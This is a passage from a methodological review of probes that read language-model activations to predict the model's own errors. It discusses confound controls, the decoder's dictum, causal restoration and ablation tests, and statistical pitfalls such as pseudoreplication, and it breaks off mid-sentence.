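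Even the corrected procedure is unsafe with nonlinear classifiers. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) used the label itself as the confound, so removing it should have left nothing to predict. Instead, a small decision tree predicting which customers would open a bank deposit improved from an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.98. When they first shuffled the features, so that these contained no information about the label, the tree still improved from 0.48 to 0.99. Regressing out the label had shifted the feature values by tiny amounts that differed between the classes, and the tree could detect these shifts. Small neural networks also improved on 7 of 10 benchmark datasets, while logistic regression got worse, as it should. The problem can also occur with real confounds, which are weaker than the label itself. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* reports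 slightly better predictions of test scores after removing sex, age and education, and attributes the improvement to leakage.

A linear error probe can therefore use confound regression if the researcher fits the regression inside each fold. A neural network probe also needs the test with shuffled features. Neither procedure removes a confound that the researcher has measured badly, and question difficulty is hard to measure.

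### Questions matched in advance

Researchers can often avoid these problems by writing matched questions. Sun and colleagues' additions, for example, all used three-digit numbers in the same format. Some additions are still harder than others, perhaps because they involve carrying. But the error detectors that Sun and colleagues trained barely worked in the early layers, where the digits of both numbers were already easy to read. If the detectors had relied on difficulty that was easy to see in the digits, they should have worked there too.

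The same detectors, trained only on bare additions, also identified errors in the steps of written solutions to word problems with more than 80% accuracy. A cue specific to the first dataset would probably not have transferred this well, although difficult digits could appear in both datasets.

### Judging a conclusion and writing one

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* compares probes with both the visible text and the output probabilities on two tasks. In verification, a model judges conclusions that the researchers supply. In generation, it writes the conclusion itself, so only the generation results concern errors in the model's own answers.

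In the verification task, half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, usually a negation. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time. Its written answers therefore have an AUROC of 0.500, far below the AUROCs of the probe and of the margin between its output scores for "yes" and "no".

Most of the gap between the answers and the probe came from a badly placed threshold. The margin was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it was on the "yes" side in every case, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt also gave 81%, mainly by shifting the margins towards zero.

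| Qwen3 verification | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUROC of the yes–no margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage over the margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of them contained neither "yes" nor "no". In both larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin was statistically significant but very small.

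The text of the problems accounts for part of the probe's overall AUROC of 0.964. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave 0.759, and a separate network that encodes text gave 0.642. A stricter control ran the same model without the premises, and a probe on its activations still scored 0.817, presumably because many altered conclusions sound less plausible. For invalid conclusions that used the same words in swapped roles, leaving out the premises reduced the score from 0.915 to 0.592. The model therefore does compute something about whether the conclusion follows, but the overall score overstates how much.

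The researchers then built a task where plausibility could not help. The model judged claims about where an ant ended up after a list of moves on a grid. Every false claim gave the true endpoint of another path, so the claim alone gave an AUROC of exactly 0.500, which is chance level. On paths of two or three moves, the probe scored 0.704 and the margin 0.587. On longer paths, which the model could not follow, the scores were 0.581 and 0.538.

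The verification results also give a little evidence about errors of judgment. The 4B model judged 82 conclusions wrongly, and a probe gave the right verdict on 52 of these (63%). Overall, the probe was right 95.0% of the time and the model 93.2%. These figures imply that replacing the model's verdicts with the probe's would fix 52 errors and introduce about 30.

In the generation task, the probes did worse than simple alternatives. Two language models judged whether each written conclusion was correct, and they agreed in at least 99% of cases. For the 4B model, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947 under a strict standard and 0.970 under a lenient one. Probes on the activations reached 0.818 and 0.837. Combining the answer features with the activations gave no improvement. Most wrong answers were fragments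 or gave only half of the conclusion, which a reader can see at once.

A probe that reads activations before the answer begins can still use the problem's difficulty, though not the answer's text. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new problems better than any probe at that position.

Label quality also mattered. A cruder rule, which counted a conclusion as correct if it shared enough keywords with the reference, passed 15.7% of the answers, compared with 5.5% under the judges' strict standard. A probe predicted the keyword labels with an AUROC of 0.856, and the visible features reached 0.870. Keyword overlap depends on the answer's wording, which activations encode, so a probe can predict this label without any information about correctness. Testing on new problems doesn't expose the error, because the same rule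 labels those too.

These results do not rule out an error signal in activations during generation. The models were small and failed in obvious ways. Trivia answers of one to three tokens vary less in length and completeness, and simple labelling rules work better on them. Kumaran and colleagues found that exact string matching agreed with a GPT-4o judge on 93.2% of Gemma's first answers. But a study of longer answers needs to report how well the visible text predicts errors before it attributes a probe's score to hidden knowledge.

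### Subtracting output confidence

Partial correlation measures how strongly two variables are related once the influence of a third has been removed. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, applied it to a probe score s and the model's loss ℓ on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The calculation has three steps:

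1. Replace every variable by its rank, so that the result doesn't depend on the scale.
2. Regress s and ℓ separately on the control variables, and keep what the regression leaves unexplained: r_x = x − C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀx, where x is the ranked s or ℓ and C holds the ranked controls and a column of ones.
3. Correlate the two remainders.

With a single control c, this reduces to

ρ = (r_sℓ − r_sc r_ℓc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_ℓc²)),

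where r_sℓ is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of s and ℓ, and so on. Suppose a probe's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the loss, and both have a correlation of 0.6 with the model's lack of confidence. The partial correlation is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.22, so more than half of the original correlation has gone.

Carmichael controlled for the probability of the most likely next token and the overall size of the activations, which reduced the correlation in GPT-2 from 0.514 to 0.289. Adding a control for the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, reduced it to 0.211. Across 14 models, the first two controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average, ranging from 43.8% to 75.8%. The remaining correlation was close to zero in some architectures.

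The 60.3% figure doesn't apply directly to probes for wrong answers. A model's loss and its confidence are bound to overlap because both come from the same output probabilities, and a wrong answer to a trivia question differs from an unexpected word in a text. Still, the result shows that a raw correlation can be a poor guide to what activations add, and that controlling for one measure of confidence may not be enough.

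Whether output confidence is a confound depends on the claim. If activity early in the network signals doubt and lowers the probability of the answer, then output confidence is an effect of that signal, and controlling for it removes part of what the researcher is looking for. The control is appropriate for claiming that the model's internal activity contains information about errors that its outputs don't, but a researcher who claims only that an error signal exists somewhere in the model doesn't need it.

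### Errors a model rejects and errors it can fix

Kumaran and colleagues report the strongest evidence that activations contain more information than the outputs. After Gemma 3 27B had judged its answer to a trivia question, they asked it for a second answer. They compared a probe at the line break after the first answer with a baseline of behavioural signals, such as the answer's probability and the model's stated confidence.

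Among wrong answers, the probe predicted whether the model would accept or reject its own answer with an AUROC of 0.958, against 0.715 for the baseline. Another analysis in the paper puts the probe's AUROC on these answers at 0.892, still far above the baseline. But because the target is again the model's verdict and every answer in this comparison is wrong, the probe detects which errors the model will notice when asked, not whether an answer is wrong.

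The second target, whether the new answer is right when the model changes a wrong one, is closer to correctness. The model changed a wrong first answer in 856 cases, and about a third of the new answers were right. The probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.614, while the behavioural baseline scored 0.475, no better than guessing.

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes at four token positions in each of 62 layers, or 248 combinations. With about 270 right and 580 wrong second answers, the standard deviation of a chance score is about 0.021. The best of 248 independent, uninformative probes would score about 0.56 on average, and a score above about 0.575 would be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The score of 0.614 is above that threshold. The search was also effectively smaller than 248, because all the main results used the same position and layer, and an earlier study had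 pointed to that position.

In a stricter test, the researchers added the probe's score to the behavioural signals in a regression, and the improvement had a p-value of about 0.002. If 248 independent probes were all uninformative, at least one would do this well about 40% of the time. The right correction is for somewhere between one and 248 tests, so this comparison alone leaves some doubt.

The text of the question and answer is another possible explanation. A baseline using word frequencies and lengths predicted the correctness of the second answer with an AUROC of 0.585. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as near chance, but if it refers to the same 856 cases, it is four standard deviations above 0.5 and only 0.03 below the probe. They report that these features added nothing to the behavioural signals, but testing this explanation directly requires comparing the features with the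 probe.

Their control for difficulty is better than most. They sampled 20 answers to each question and used the share that were correct to measure how hard the question is for this particular model. The probe still improved predictions of the second answer's correctness after they controlled for this share.

Replications make it more likely that the effect is real. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe predicted whether the model's second answer would be right after a wrong first answer with an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.568 for the baseline. On a task where the model labels the relation between two sentences, the probe's AUROC was 0.862 and the baseline was at chance. But that task has only three possible labels, so the first wrong label may itself help predict whether the next one will be right. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that activations contain some information about which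 errors a model can fix, but the amount is small for the larger model on trivia.

### Another model's activations

A probe can predict a model's errors better than the visible text and the output probabilities do, and still detect only that a question is hard for models in general. To show that the signal is about the model itself, researchers need to compare the probe with an outside predictor of the same model's errors.

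Ashuach and colleagues tested probes on other question-answering models and on an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers and doesn't answer questions. Over all the questions, the embedding model's probe predicted errors almost as well as a probe on the answering model's own activations for factual questions, and equally well for mathematics. When they reduced each question to its names and nouns, much of the predictive power remained for factual questions. Topic familiarity therefore explains a good part of what error probes detect.

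On factual questions where two models differed, a probe on a model's own activations had a small advantage over outside probes, but the scores were low. For Gemma 2 9B on TriviaQA, the gain averaged 0.034 across layers, which was 6.8% of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. This implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. Even at the best layer, the same calculation gives about 0.48 and 0.56. Over all TriviaQA questions, it gives 0.73 and 0.75, so a probe that looks useful on the full test is close to guessing on the questions where the models differed.

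Disagreement between models also makes a test harder for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. Models tend to differ on questions near the limit of their ability, where a small change in wording might change the answer. Low scores on these questions show that current probes extract little information about the model from its activations, though the activations may still contain more.

In mathematics, probes on another model's activations often did better than probes on the model's own. On grade-school problems where the models differed, the advantage was 0.09 to 0.15 at the best layer for all three smaller models. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success in mathematics depends mainly on the structure of the problem, which any model can encode, while success on trivia depends on which facts the particular model memorised.

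### Recall and truth

If a model's own activations help a probe predict correctness mainly on questions about memorised facts, the probe may be detecting whether the model is recalling something, true or false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by separating two kinds of wrong answer. A model trained on little text about Brenda Johnston may guess a city when asked where she was born. The same model may say Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city.

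They asked Llama 3 8B to complete 12,293 factual statements. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the name to the rest of the sentence and measured how much the model's output changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated with the name. This gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Detection methods distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, compared with about 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors.

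A single score can hide such a difference. The AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by how common each kind is. If a detector scored 0.90 on the unassociated errors and 0.60 on the associated ones, its overall AUROC on this dataset would be 0.85. Associated errors also make up a larger share of errors for well-known subjects. Among the most popular third of names, associated errors were 14% of all answers and unassociated errors were 34%, compared with 1% and 94% among the least popular third. A monitor would therefore miss a larger share of errors on the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

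The sorting procedure partly builds in this result. Cheang and colleagues selected the associated errors because the name influenced them as strongly as it influences correct answers, so we should expect the two to look alike inside the model. They acknowledge this for the flow of information they had blocked, but point out that changing the activations at the name and at the last token also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. When they trained the model to decline to answer, it learned to do so for 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones. These results are convincing evidence that a common kind of error looks much like successful recall, but they don't prove that no part of the activations distinguishes the two.

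Recall and self-knowledge partly overlap, because what a model can recall depends on its training. A probe that detects failed recall therefore detects something about the model, and could be useful for flagging guesses. It would not flag the answer in the Obama and Chicago example.

### Which controls to adopt

Matching in advance works better for language models than for brains, because researchers can write as many questions as they need. In the grid task, for example, the false claims had exactly the same distribution as the true ones. With existing datasets, reporting the AUROC within each level of difficulty is safer than deleting questions until the levels balance. The best measure of difficulty is probably how often the model answers the question correctly over repeated samples, which has no close equivalent in brain-scanning studies.

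Confound regression also works for linear probes if the researcher fits it inside each fold. It is a poor choice for neural network probes, and it removes only what the measured variable explains linearly. For answer text and output confidence, a direct comparison is simpler. The researcher trains one predictor on difficulty, visible features of the answer and several measures of output confidence, trains a second on the same inputs plus the probe's score, and tests both on new questions. Snoek and colleagues warn that adding confounds to a classifier's inputs doesn't control for them, because the classifier's overall performance doesn't show which input produced it. The difference in performance between the two predictors shows how much the probe adds, and it needs a confidence interval.

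Researchers who claim that the signal is about the model itself still need to compare the model with another capable model, and to report the results separately for the questions where the two models differ.

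## Decoding information the model never uses

Suppose a probe predicts a model's errors better than question difficulty, answer text and output confidence do, and better than a probe on any other model does. The model's activations then contain information about its errors, but the model may not use that information. The researcher added the probe, and the model's later layers may not compute anything similar.

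### The decoder's dictum

Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) coined the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle, which they reject, that successful decoding is strong evidence about what a pattern of brain activity represents. In *Multivariate pattern analysis and the search for neural representations*, Gessell, Geib and De Brigard summarise the objection by saying that a gap remains between the information the classifier uses and the information the brain represents. A classifier can use any difference between patterns that helps to sort them, whether or not another part of the brain responds to it.

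Decoding can also succeed when the system stores information in a different form from the one the researcher has in mind. In one simulation, a "brain" of 17 voxels stores each whole number from 0 to 99,999 as 17 binary digits, one per voxel. The researcher wrongly assumes that it codes each number by its five decimal digits. Using nine tenths of the numbers, the researcher fits linear regressions that predict each binary digit from the decimal digits. The regressions then predict a binary pattern for each remaining number, and the researcher ranks the 10,000 true patterns by how closely they match that prediction. The correct pattern ranks at the 70th percentile on average, compared with the 50th for guessing.

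Decoding succeeds even though the patterns contain no decimal digits, because the two notations are systematically related. The first binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 up, so the first decimal digit determines it unless that digit is 6. The last binary digit is 1 for odd numbers, and odd decimal digits are slightly larger on average than even ones. Similarly, an error probe might succeed on a model that stores how familiar a name is, which is related to error, but no estimate of error itself.

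Gessell and colleagues give a simpler case, in which every living thing in a set of pictures is small and every non-living thing is large. Classifiers for "living" and "small" will then sort the brain patterns identically. An experiment with large animals and small tools would separate the two labels, and they accept that this is the best response in practice, but they argue that some further category will always fit the new data equally well. This objection may be right in principle, but it applies to almost any scientific measurement, and to causal tests too.

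One proposed fix is to link decoding to behaviour. A linear classifier's confidence is highest for patterns far from its boundary. If volunteers also respond faster or more accurately on trials with such patterns, the classifier has found a difference that affects their responses, or one that correlates with something that does. The method can't distinguish these two possibilities, which is a serious limitation. Two brain areas that receive the same signal will both predict the response, even if only one of them passes the signal on.

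### Information, usable information and use

Whether decoding shows that a system represents something also depends on what "represents" means. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three meanings. In the weakest, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. In the second, the information must be relevant to the system's goals and in a form that later processing could read. In the strongest, the information must actually affect later processing or behaviour.

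Baker and colleagues do not treat the strongest meaning as the correct one, and they make a good case for studying decodability. The claim that a brain area holds some information in linear form is falsifiable, because a linear decoder may fail to find it. Decodability can also show what a stage of processing achieves. The signals leaving the retina already contain information about which object a person is looking at. Later stages can't add to that information, but they can make it easier to read, and a linear decoder can measure the improvement.

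The weakest meaning is too permissive for claims about unreliability, since under it the length of a question would represent the model's unreliability whenever long questions are harder. A linear probe gives evidence for the second meaning, that the information is in a convenient form. Many researchers then assume that the model probably uses the information, which Baker and colleagues call reasonable but not always justified. A researcher who wants to explain a particular mistake needs the strongest meaning. To say that a model answered wrongly because it misjudged its own reliability, the researcher has to show that the judgement affected the answer.

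Researchers can reasonably use "represents" in a weaker sense if they specify that sense. "The model knows when it is wrong" is harder to defend this way, because most readers will take it to mean that the model can act on the information.

### Early tests on language models

Researchers who probed language models for grammar met this problem before error probes became common. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as verb tense could not help with the judgement. Probes could still recover the property from the trained models, and much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings. In synthetic tasks, the models even encoded properties that varied at random.

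Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to test for use in *Amnesic Probing*, which deletes a property from the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. In the simplest case, a linear probe with weights w reads the property. The researcher replaces every activation vector h with

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w,

which removes the component the probe was reading. A new probe may find the property in what remains, so the researcher trains another one, removes its component too, and repeats until linear probes do no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues then measured how well BERT predicted missing words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. How accurately a probe could read a property turned out to be a poor guide to how much its removal hurt the model.

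*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists amnesic probing as one of several statistical remedies that researchers have introduced case by case. The method is imperfect because removing a direction also removes anything else the model stores along it, and may leave behind information that is not linearly readable.

### Restoring an error signal

Kumaran and colleagues ran causal tests at the line break after Gemma 3 27B's answer, where their probe had predicted whether the model would endorse that answer. To measure how well the model itself detects errors, they used

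d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of right answers the model endorses, F is the share of wrong answers it endorses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal distribution. A model that endorses right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0. Over the full dataset, Gemma's d′ was 1.67.

The restoration experiment used 1,000 trivia questions and had three steps:

1. They showed the model each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and stored the activations. On these questions d′ was 1.17.
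2. They ran the model again with the answer blanked out, replacing the embedding of each answer token with the average embedding at that position over 100 other questions. Error detection almost vanished, with a d′ of 0.09.
3. They kept the answer blanked out but put back the stored activations at one token and one layer. They repeated this for five tokens at different layers.

Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering (0.89 − 0.09)/(1.17 − 0.09), or 74%, of what the corruption had removed. Restoring the last token of the answer at layer 15 recovered about 100%, as did restoring the last token of the prompt at layer 35. Those two results are less informative, because the first may just give the model its answer back and the second restores the activations from which the model is about to produce its verdict. The line break is not part of the answer, and it comes before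 the instruction to check the answer, so whatever the model stores there cannot depend on that instruction.

The other two tokens were the one immediately after the line break and one several tokens later. Probes could predict the model's verdict from both, but restoring them had no effect at any layer. This is strong evidence against the decoder's dictum. Requiring that probes also predict the model's behaviour would not repair the dictum, because these probes already do.

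### Removing it

Kumaran and colleagues next ran the model on intact prompts and instead removed information, by replacing a token's activations at one layer with an average over 200 other trials. These trials included equal numbers of endorsed and rejected answers, both right and wrong, so the average was not skewed towards any verdict.

Removing the line break's information changed d′ by at most 0.062 at any layer. Removing the last answer token's information reduced d′ to −0.21 at layer 22 but had no effect by layer 30, presumably because the model had already copied what it needed to other tokens. At layer 27, removing both tokens' information reduced d′ from 1.20 to 0.31, a loss about twice the sum of the separate losses. Removing only the answer token's information reduced it to 0.82.

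They describe this as "consistent with" the two tokens carrying the signal redundantly. The drop in d′ from 0.82 to 0.31 is unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error is roughly 0.13 with 1,000 questions and the full dataset's mix of right and wrong answers. However, the extra loss appeared only between layers 25 and 29, and they found it while testing many layers. They report the same overall pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B, which makes the finding more convincing.

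The experiments don't show which information at the line break the model uses. Restoring a token restores everything stored there, which may include a copy of the answer that later layers could evaluate directly. Restoration worked best in the same layers where the probes did best, which suggests that the model uses the evaluation stored there, but this evidence is indirect.

The signal also isn't specific to the model's own answers. In another experiment, Kumaran and colleagues showed the model wrong answers written by GPT-4o and attributed them to a "candidate". The model rejected these more reliably than its own mistakes, with a d′ of 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.78 for its own answers to the same questions. A probe trained on the model's own answers predicted its verdicts on the moderately easy wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.84. The model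 therefore seems to use a general check of whether an answer fits a question, which it can also apply to its own answers.

### The right answer inside a wrong one

A model can also fail to act on information that would have corrected its answer. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tests small models on a simple lookup task. The prompt assigns a word to one key, such as "apple" to KEY1, and another word to a second key. Filler text follows each assignment, and the second word keeps reappearing in it. The prompt then asks for the word assigned to KEY1. With about 50 possible words, guessing is right about 2% of the time.

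With 256 tokens of filler after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 20% of trials. In most of its errors, it gave one of the other possible words. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right word 73.9% of the time. A probe on the middle layer did so only 8.3% of the time, so the information became easy to read late in the network. When Karim and colleagues doubled the filler, the model got every trial wrong, and the probe was right on 39.0% of the errors.

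They express the gap as a ratio,

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H),

where V is the right word, Y is the model's choice among the possible words, H is the final-layer activations, and I(V; Y) is the mutual information, meaning how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about V. The ratio can't exceed 1, because the model computes its choice from those activations. It is low when the activations identify the right word but the choice does not.

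Karim and colleagues call this information "present but not used", which is slightly too strong. The model's output scores are also a linear readout of the final layer (after a rescaling step), so the probe and the model differ mainly in the weights they apply. The probe was trained on trials of the same kind, so it could learn to discount the distracting word. The model may have used the right word's signal but given it too little weight. In a separate run of the same task, the right word's output score was on average only 1.8 below the best wrong word's, which suggests that it often remained competitive.

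Information about the right answer is also different from a signal that the model's answer is wrong. An error detector could work by comparing the word the probe predicts with the word the model outputs, like Sun and colleagues' detectors for arithmetic, even if the model had not detected its own error.

### Two sufficient pathways

Kumaran and colleagues found that restoring the line break repairs error detection but removing it does no harm. These results are compatible, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a tiny network in which both occur. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1.

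| Intervention | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | 1 |

A common test of an explanation is to switch off every unit it leaves out and check that the output stays the same. "Only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all pass this test. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help, because A and B play identical roles. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 changes Y from 0 to 1, which rules out "only B matters". The same test on B rules out "only A matters", so the correct explanation is "both matter".

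Ablating a signal often fails to change a model's behaviour because redundant pathways compensate, which is known as the hydra effect. Researchers therefore need to insert the signal as well as remove it.

Removal and restoration tests together can still miss a unit that contributes. Suppose three units copy X, and Y is 1 if at least two of them are 1. Removing any one unit changes nothing, because the other two still agree. If the researcher first sets all three to 0, restoring any one also changes nothing, because Y needs two. A researcher testing one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network uses none of them. The two tokens where Kumaran and colleagues' probes succeeded but restoration failed could belong to such a group. Removing them one at a time also had no effect, so neither is necessary or sufficient alone, but showing that the model never uses them would require testing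 combinations. In a large network the relevant combinations may vary with the context, and nobody has a general way to find them.

### Patching a single direction

A more precise experiment would copy only the error signal from one run to another, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such an experiment can create an effect through a pathway the model doesn't normally use for that information.

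Suppose the activations consist of two numbers, (a, b). The first is +1 when the model's answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in normal operation, but later layers would change the verdict if it increased. A probe along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 separates right from wrong answers perfectly, because a differs between them and b stays at 0.

The researcher now takes a run with a wrong answer, (−1, 0), and gives it the component along v from a run with a right answer, (1, 0). The two components differ by √2, so the patched activation is

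(−1, 0) + √2 · v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

This changes the second number, b, from 0 to 1, which changes the verdict. The researcher would conclude that the model uses v to pass on whether the answer is right, although b never carries that information. Copying the whole activation instead gives (1, 0), which leaves b at 0 and the verdict unchanged. Researchers are likely to find a direction like v when they search for the direction with the largest patching effect, because v combines a number that varies and another that affects the verdict.

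Comparing the result with a patch of the whole activation is therefore a useful check. Kumaran and colleagues copied whole activations, so this illusion doesn't affect their result, but they also can't tell which part of the line break's activations the model uses.

### Steering and model size

Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations and measures the change in the output. Wu and colleagues tested this method with concepts such as Paris. The direction for Paris was the average activation over sentences about Paris minus the average over neutral sentences. They added it while the model read neutral prompts and measured how much more likely words related to Paris became.

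In a simple version of the experiment, the effect of steering rose steadily with size across five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the models were not steered equally strongly. This version added a fixed multiple of the raw direction at a fixed layer and measured the probability of a single token. The added vector was between 12% and 27% of the size of the activations, with no clear relation to the number of parameters.

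Wu and colleagues corrected the steering strength by adding c‖h‖d/‖d‖ to the activations h, where d is the direction and c sets the strength as a fraction of ‖h‖. They also compared the target words with those of a control concept, such as Tokyo for Paris, and required random directions to have no such effect. The results still depended on the layer and strength. Two thirds of the way through the network, with c = 1, the shares of concepts that passed all the tests were 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest, which looks more like a decline. When they chose the layer and strength using other concepts, the shares were 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The effect then grew by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73. They interpreted this as no detectable trend, but it doesn't rule one out.

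They conclude that the apparent trend disappears if any one of three choices (raw units, the single-token measure, or a fixed layer and strength) is corrected. Their data don't quite establish this. With the better measure but the original units and layer, the slope was 0.22 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, which only just includes zero. The fully corrected version had an interval from −2.87 to 4.05, too wide to support much of a conclusion. The original trend is clearly unreliable, but how much each choice contributed to it remains uncertain. Anyone who claims that larger models make more use of their error signals would need to make the same corrections.

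Even a well-controlled steering effect shows only that a direction can influence the output, not that the model normally uses it. The audit also found that being able to decode a concept from single neurons doesn't mean those neurons can steer the model toward it. Forcing the neurons most selective for a concept to stay active degraded the text without bringing up the concept, while adding a direction spread over many neurons did bring it up.

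### Lesions and brain stimulation

Neuroscientists also use causal evidence to decide whether the brain uses the information in a particular area. Baker and colleagues cite experiments in which changing activity in a motion-sensitive brain area altered monkeys' judgements of which way dots were moving. Stimulating the fusiform face area can make people see face-like images, and damage to it impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities. These effects are better evidence that the area contributes to seeing faces than a classifier could provide.

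These interventions are coarse, though, and often affect a whole region instead of particular cells or circuits. A patient with brain damage also can't repeat the test without the damage. With a language model, a researcher can run the same question with and without an intervention, changing nothing else, and then intervene at the next token or layer. Kumaran and colleagues' restoration experiment has no close equivalent in a human brain, because nobody can record all the activity in an area on one trial and write it back on another.

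Results can be hard to interpret even with this greater precision. The strongest evidence from lesions is often a double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one ability more than another and damage to a second area does the reverse. Wu and colleagues looked for one by switching off neurons selective for Chinese or English. When they ranked neurons by how much they affected the model's loss, switching off the Chinese neurons impaired Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but switching off the English neurons had the reverse effect in only five. When they ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to each language, each effect appeared in seven of nine models. The two rankings select different neurons because a neuron can respond strongly to a language without contributing much to how the model processes it.

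Interventions can also put a model into a state it never reaches by itself. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that averaging activations for right and wrong answers doesn't produce a neutral judgement, just as averaging the embeddings of "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't produce "mediocre". If the model fails after its activations are replaced with such an average, the failure may partly reflect how unusual the average is. This concern applies less to their restoration experiment, because the activations they put back came from an ordinary run on the same question, although the surrounding activations did not.

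### What a monitor needs

An engineer may reply that a monitor only has to predict errors, so it doesn't matter whether the model uses the signal. Brain-computer interfaces, which let people control devices through brain activity, offer some support for this view. Baker and colleagues point out that activity related to an intended movement could control a robotic arm even if it drives no muscles. But they also cite research on monkeys, where the patterns that work well in such interfaces may be largely limited to ones the brain already produces, presumably because it uses them.

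The reply is right about prediction, since a probe's advantage over the visible text and the output probabilities remains whatever a causal experiment shows. An unused signal may even be more valuable to a monitor than a used one. When a model uses a signal to correct an error, the error never reaches the user, so a monitor is most useful for errors the model doesn't correct. Karim and colleagues' probe identified the right word on most of the trials where the model gave a wrong one. By contrast, the signal that Kumaran and colleagues studied follows the model's own verdict, so a monitor that relied on it would tend to miss the same errors as the model.

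The reply does not rescue claims about what the model knows or why it fails. It gives no reason to expect that strengthening the signal will make the model more cautious, or that the model can report its uncertainty if someone asks. It also doesn't show that the signal will survive further training. If nothing in the model depends on a signal, training has no direct reason to preserve it, and a probe that worked on the old version may fail on the new one. (A signal in use can also change, so causal evidence is no guarantee of stability.)

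### When to claim use

The decoder's dictum fails for language models as it does for brains. But unlike with brains, researchers can directly test whether a language model uses a signal, so a paper claiming that a model uses its error signal, or knows when it is wrong, has little reason to rely on a probe alone. Researchers should restore the signal where it is missing and remove it where it is present, both alone and together with likely duplicates. They should also apply the same interventions where a probe succeeds but they expect no effect. Finding no effect at a single token is weak evidence that the model ignores the information there.

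Kumaran and colleagues come closest to this standard. Their experiments make it likely that Gemma 3 27B judges an answer using information at the line break after it. They provide weaker evidence that this information is the error signal their probe reads, and they do not show that the signal affects the first answer, which the model has already written by then. Most other published error probes support only the claim that errors are decodable.

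## From a probe score to a safety claim

A monitor can work even if the model never uses the signal that the monitor reads, so a developer may be satisfied with a probe that only predicts errors. But a safety claim is about how the monitor will perform after release, and the probe's score only measures its performance on one set of test questions. Users will ask questions unlike any in the dataset, sometimes in much longer prompts than the researchers tested, and the developer will update the model. The most serious failures may also be so rare that the test set contains none.

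### Two rats, twenty measurements

Any claim about new cases depends on how many independent cases the researcher has observed. Pseudoreplication is the error of treating data points as independent samples when they are not. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives the example of two rats from a population with a true average of 50, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true value. Averaging each rat's measurements first leaves two data points and an interval of −46.3 to 119.4. The second interval is almost useless, but it correctly reflects how little a researcher can learn about a population from two rats. Measuring the same rats more often would narrow only the first interval.

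The error also produces false positives. If measurements within each group of ten have a correlation of 0.30, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 37% of the time. Lazic checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers. Another 36% may have had it but didn't report enough detail to tell.

Brain-imaging researchers deal with this problem by choosing between fixed-effects and random-effects analyses. A fixed-effects analysis pools all the scans and considers only the noise within each volunteer, so its conclusion applies only to the people in the study. A random-effects analysis treats the volunteers as a sample from a population. With N volunteers and n scans each, the variance of the group average is

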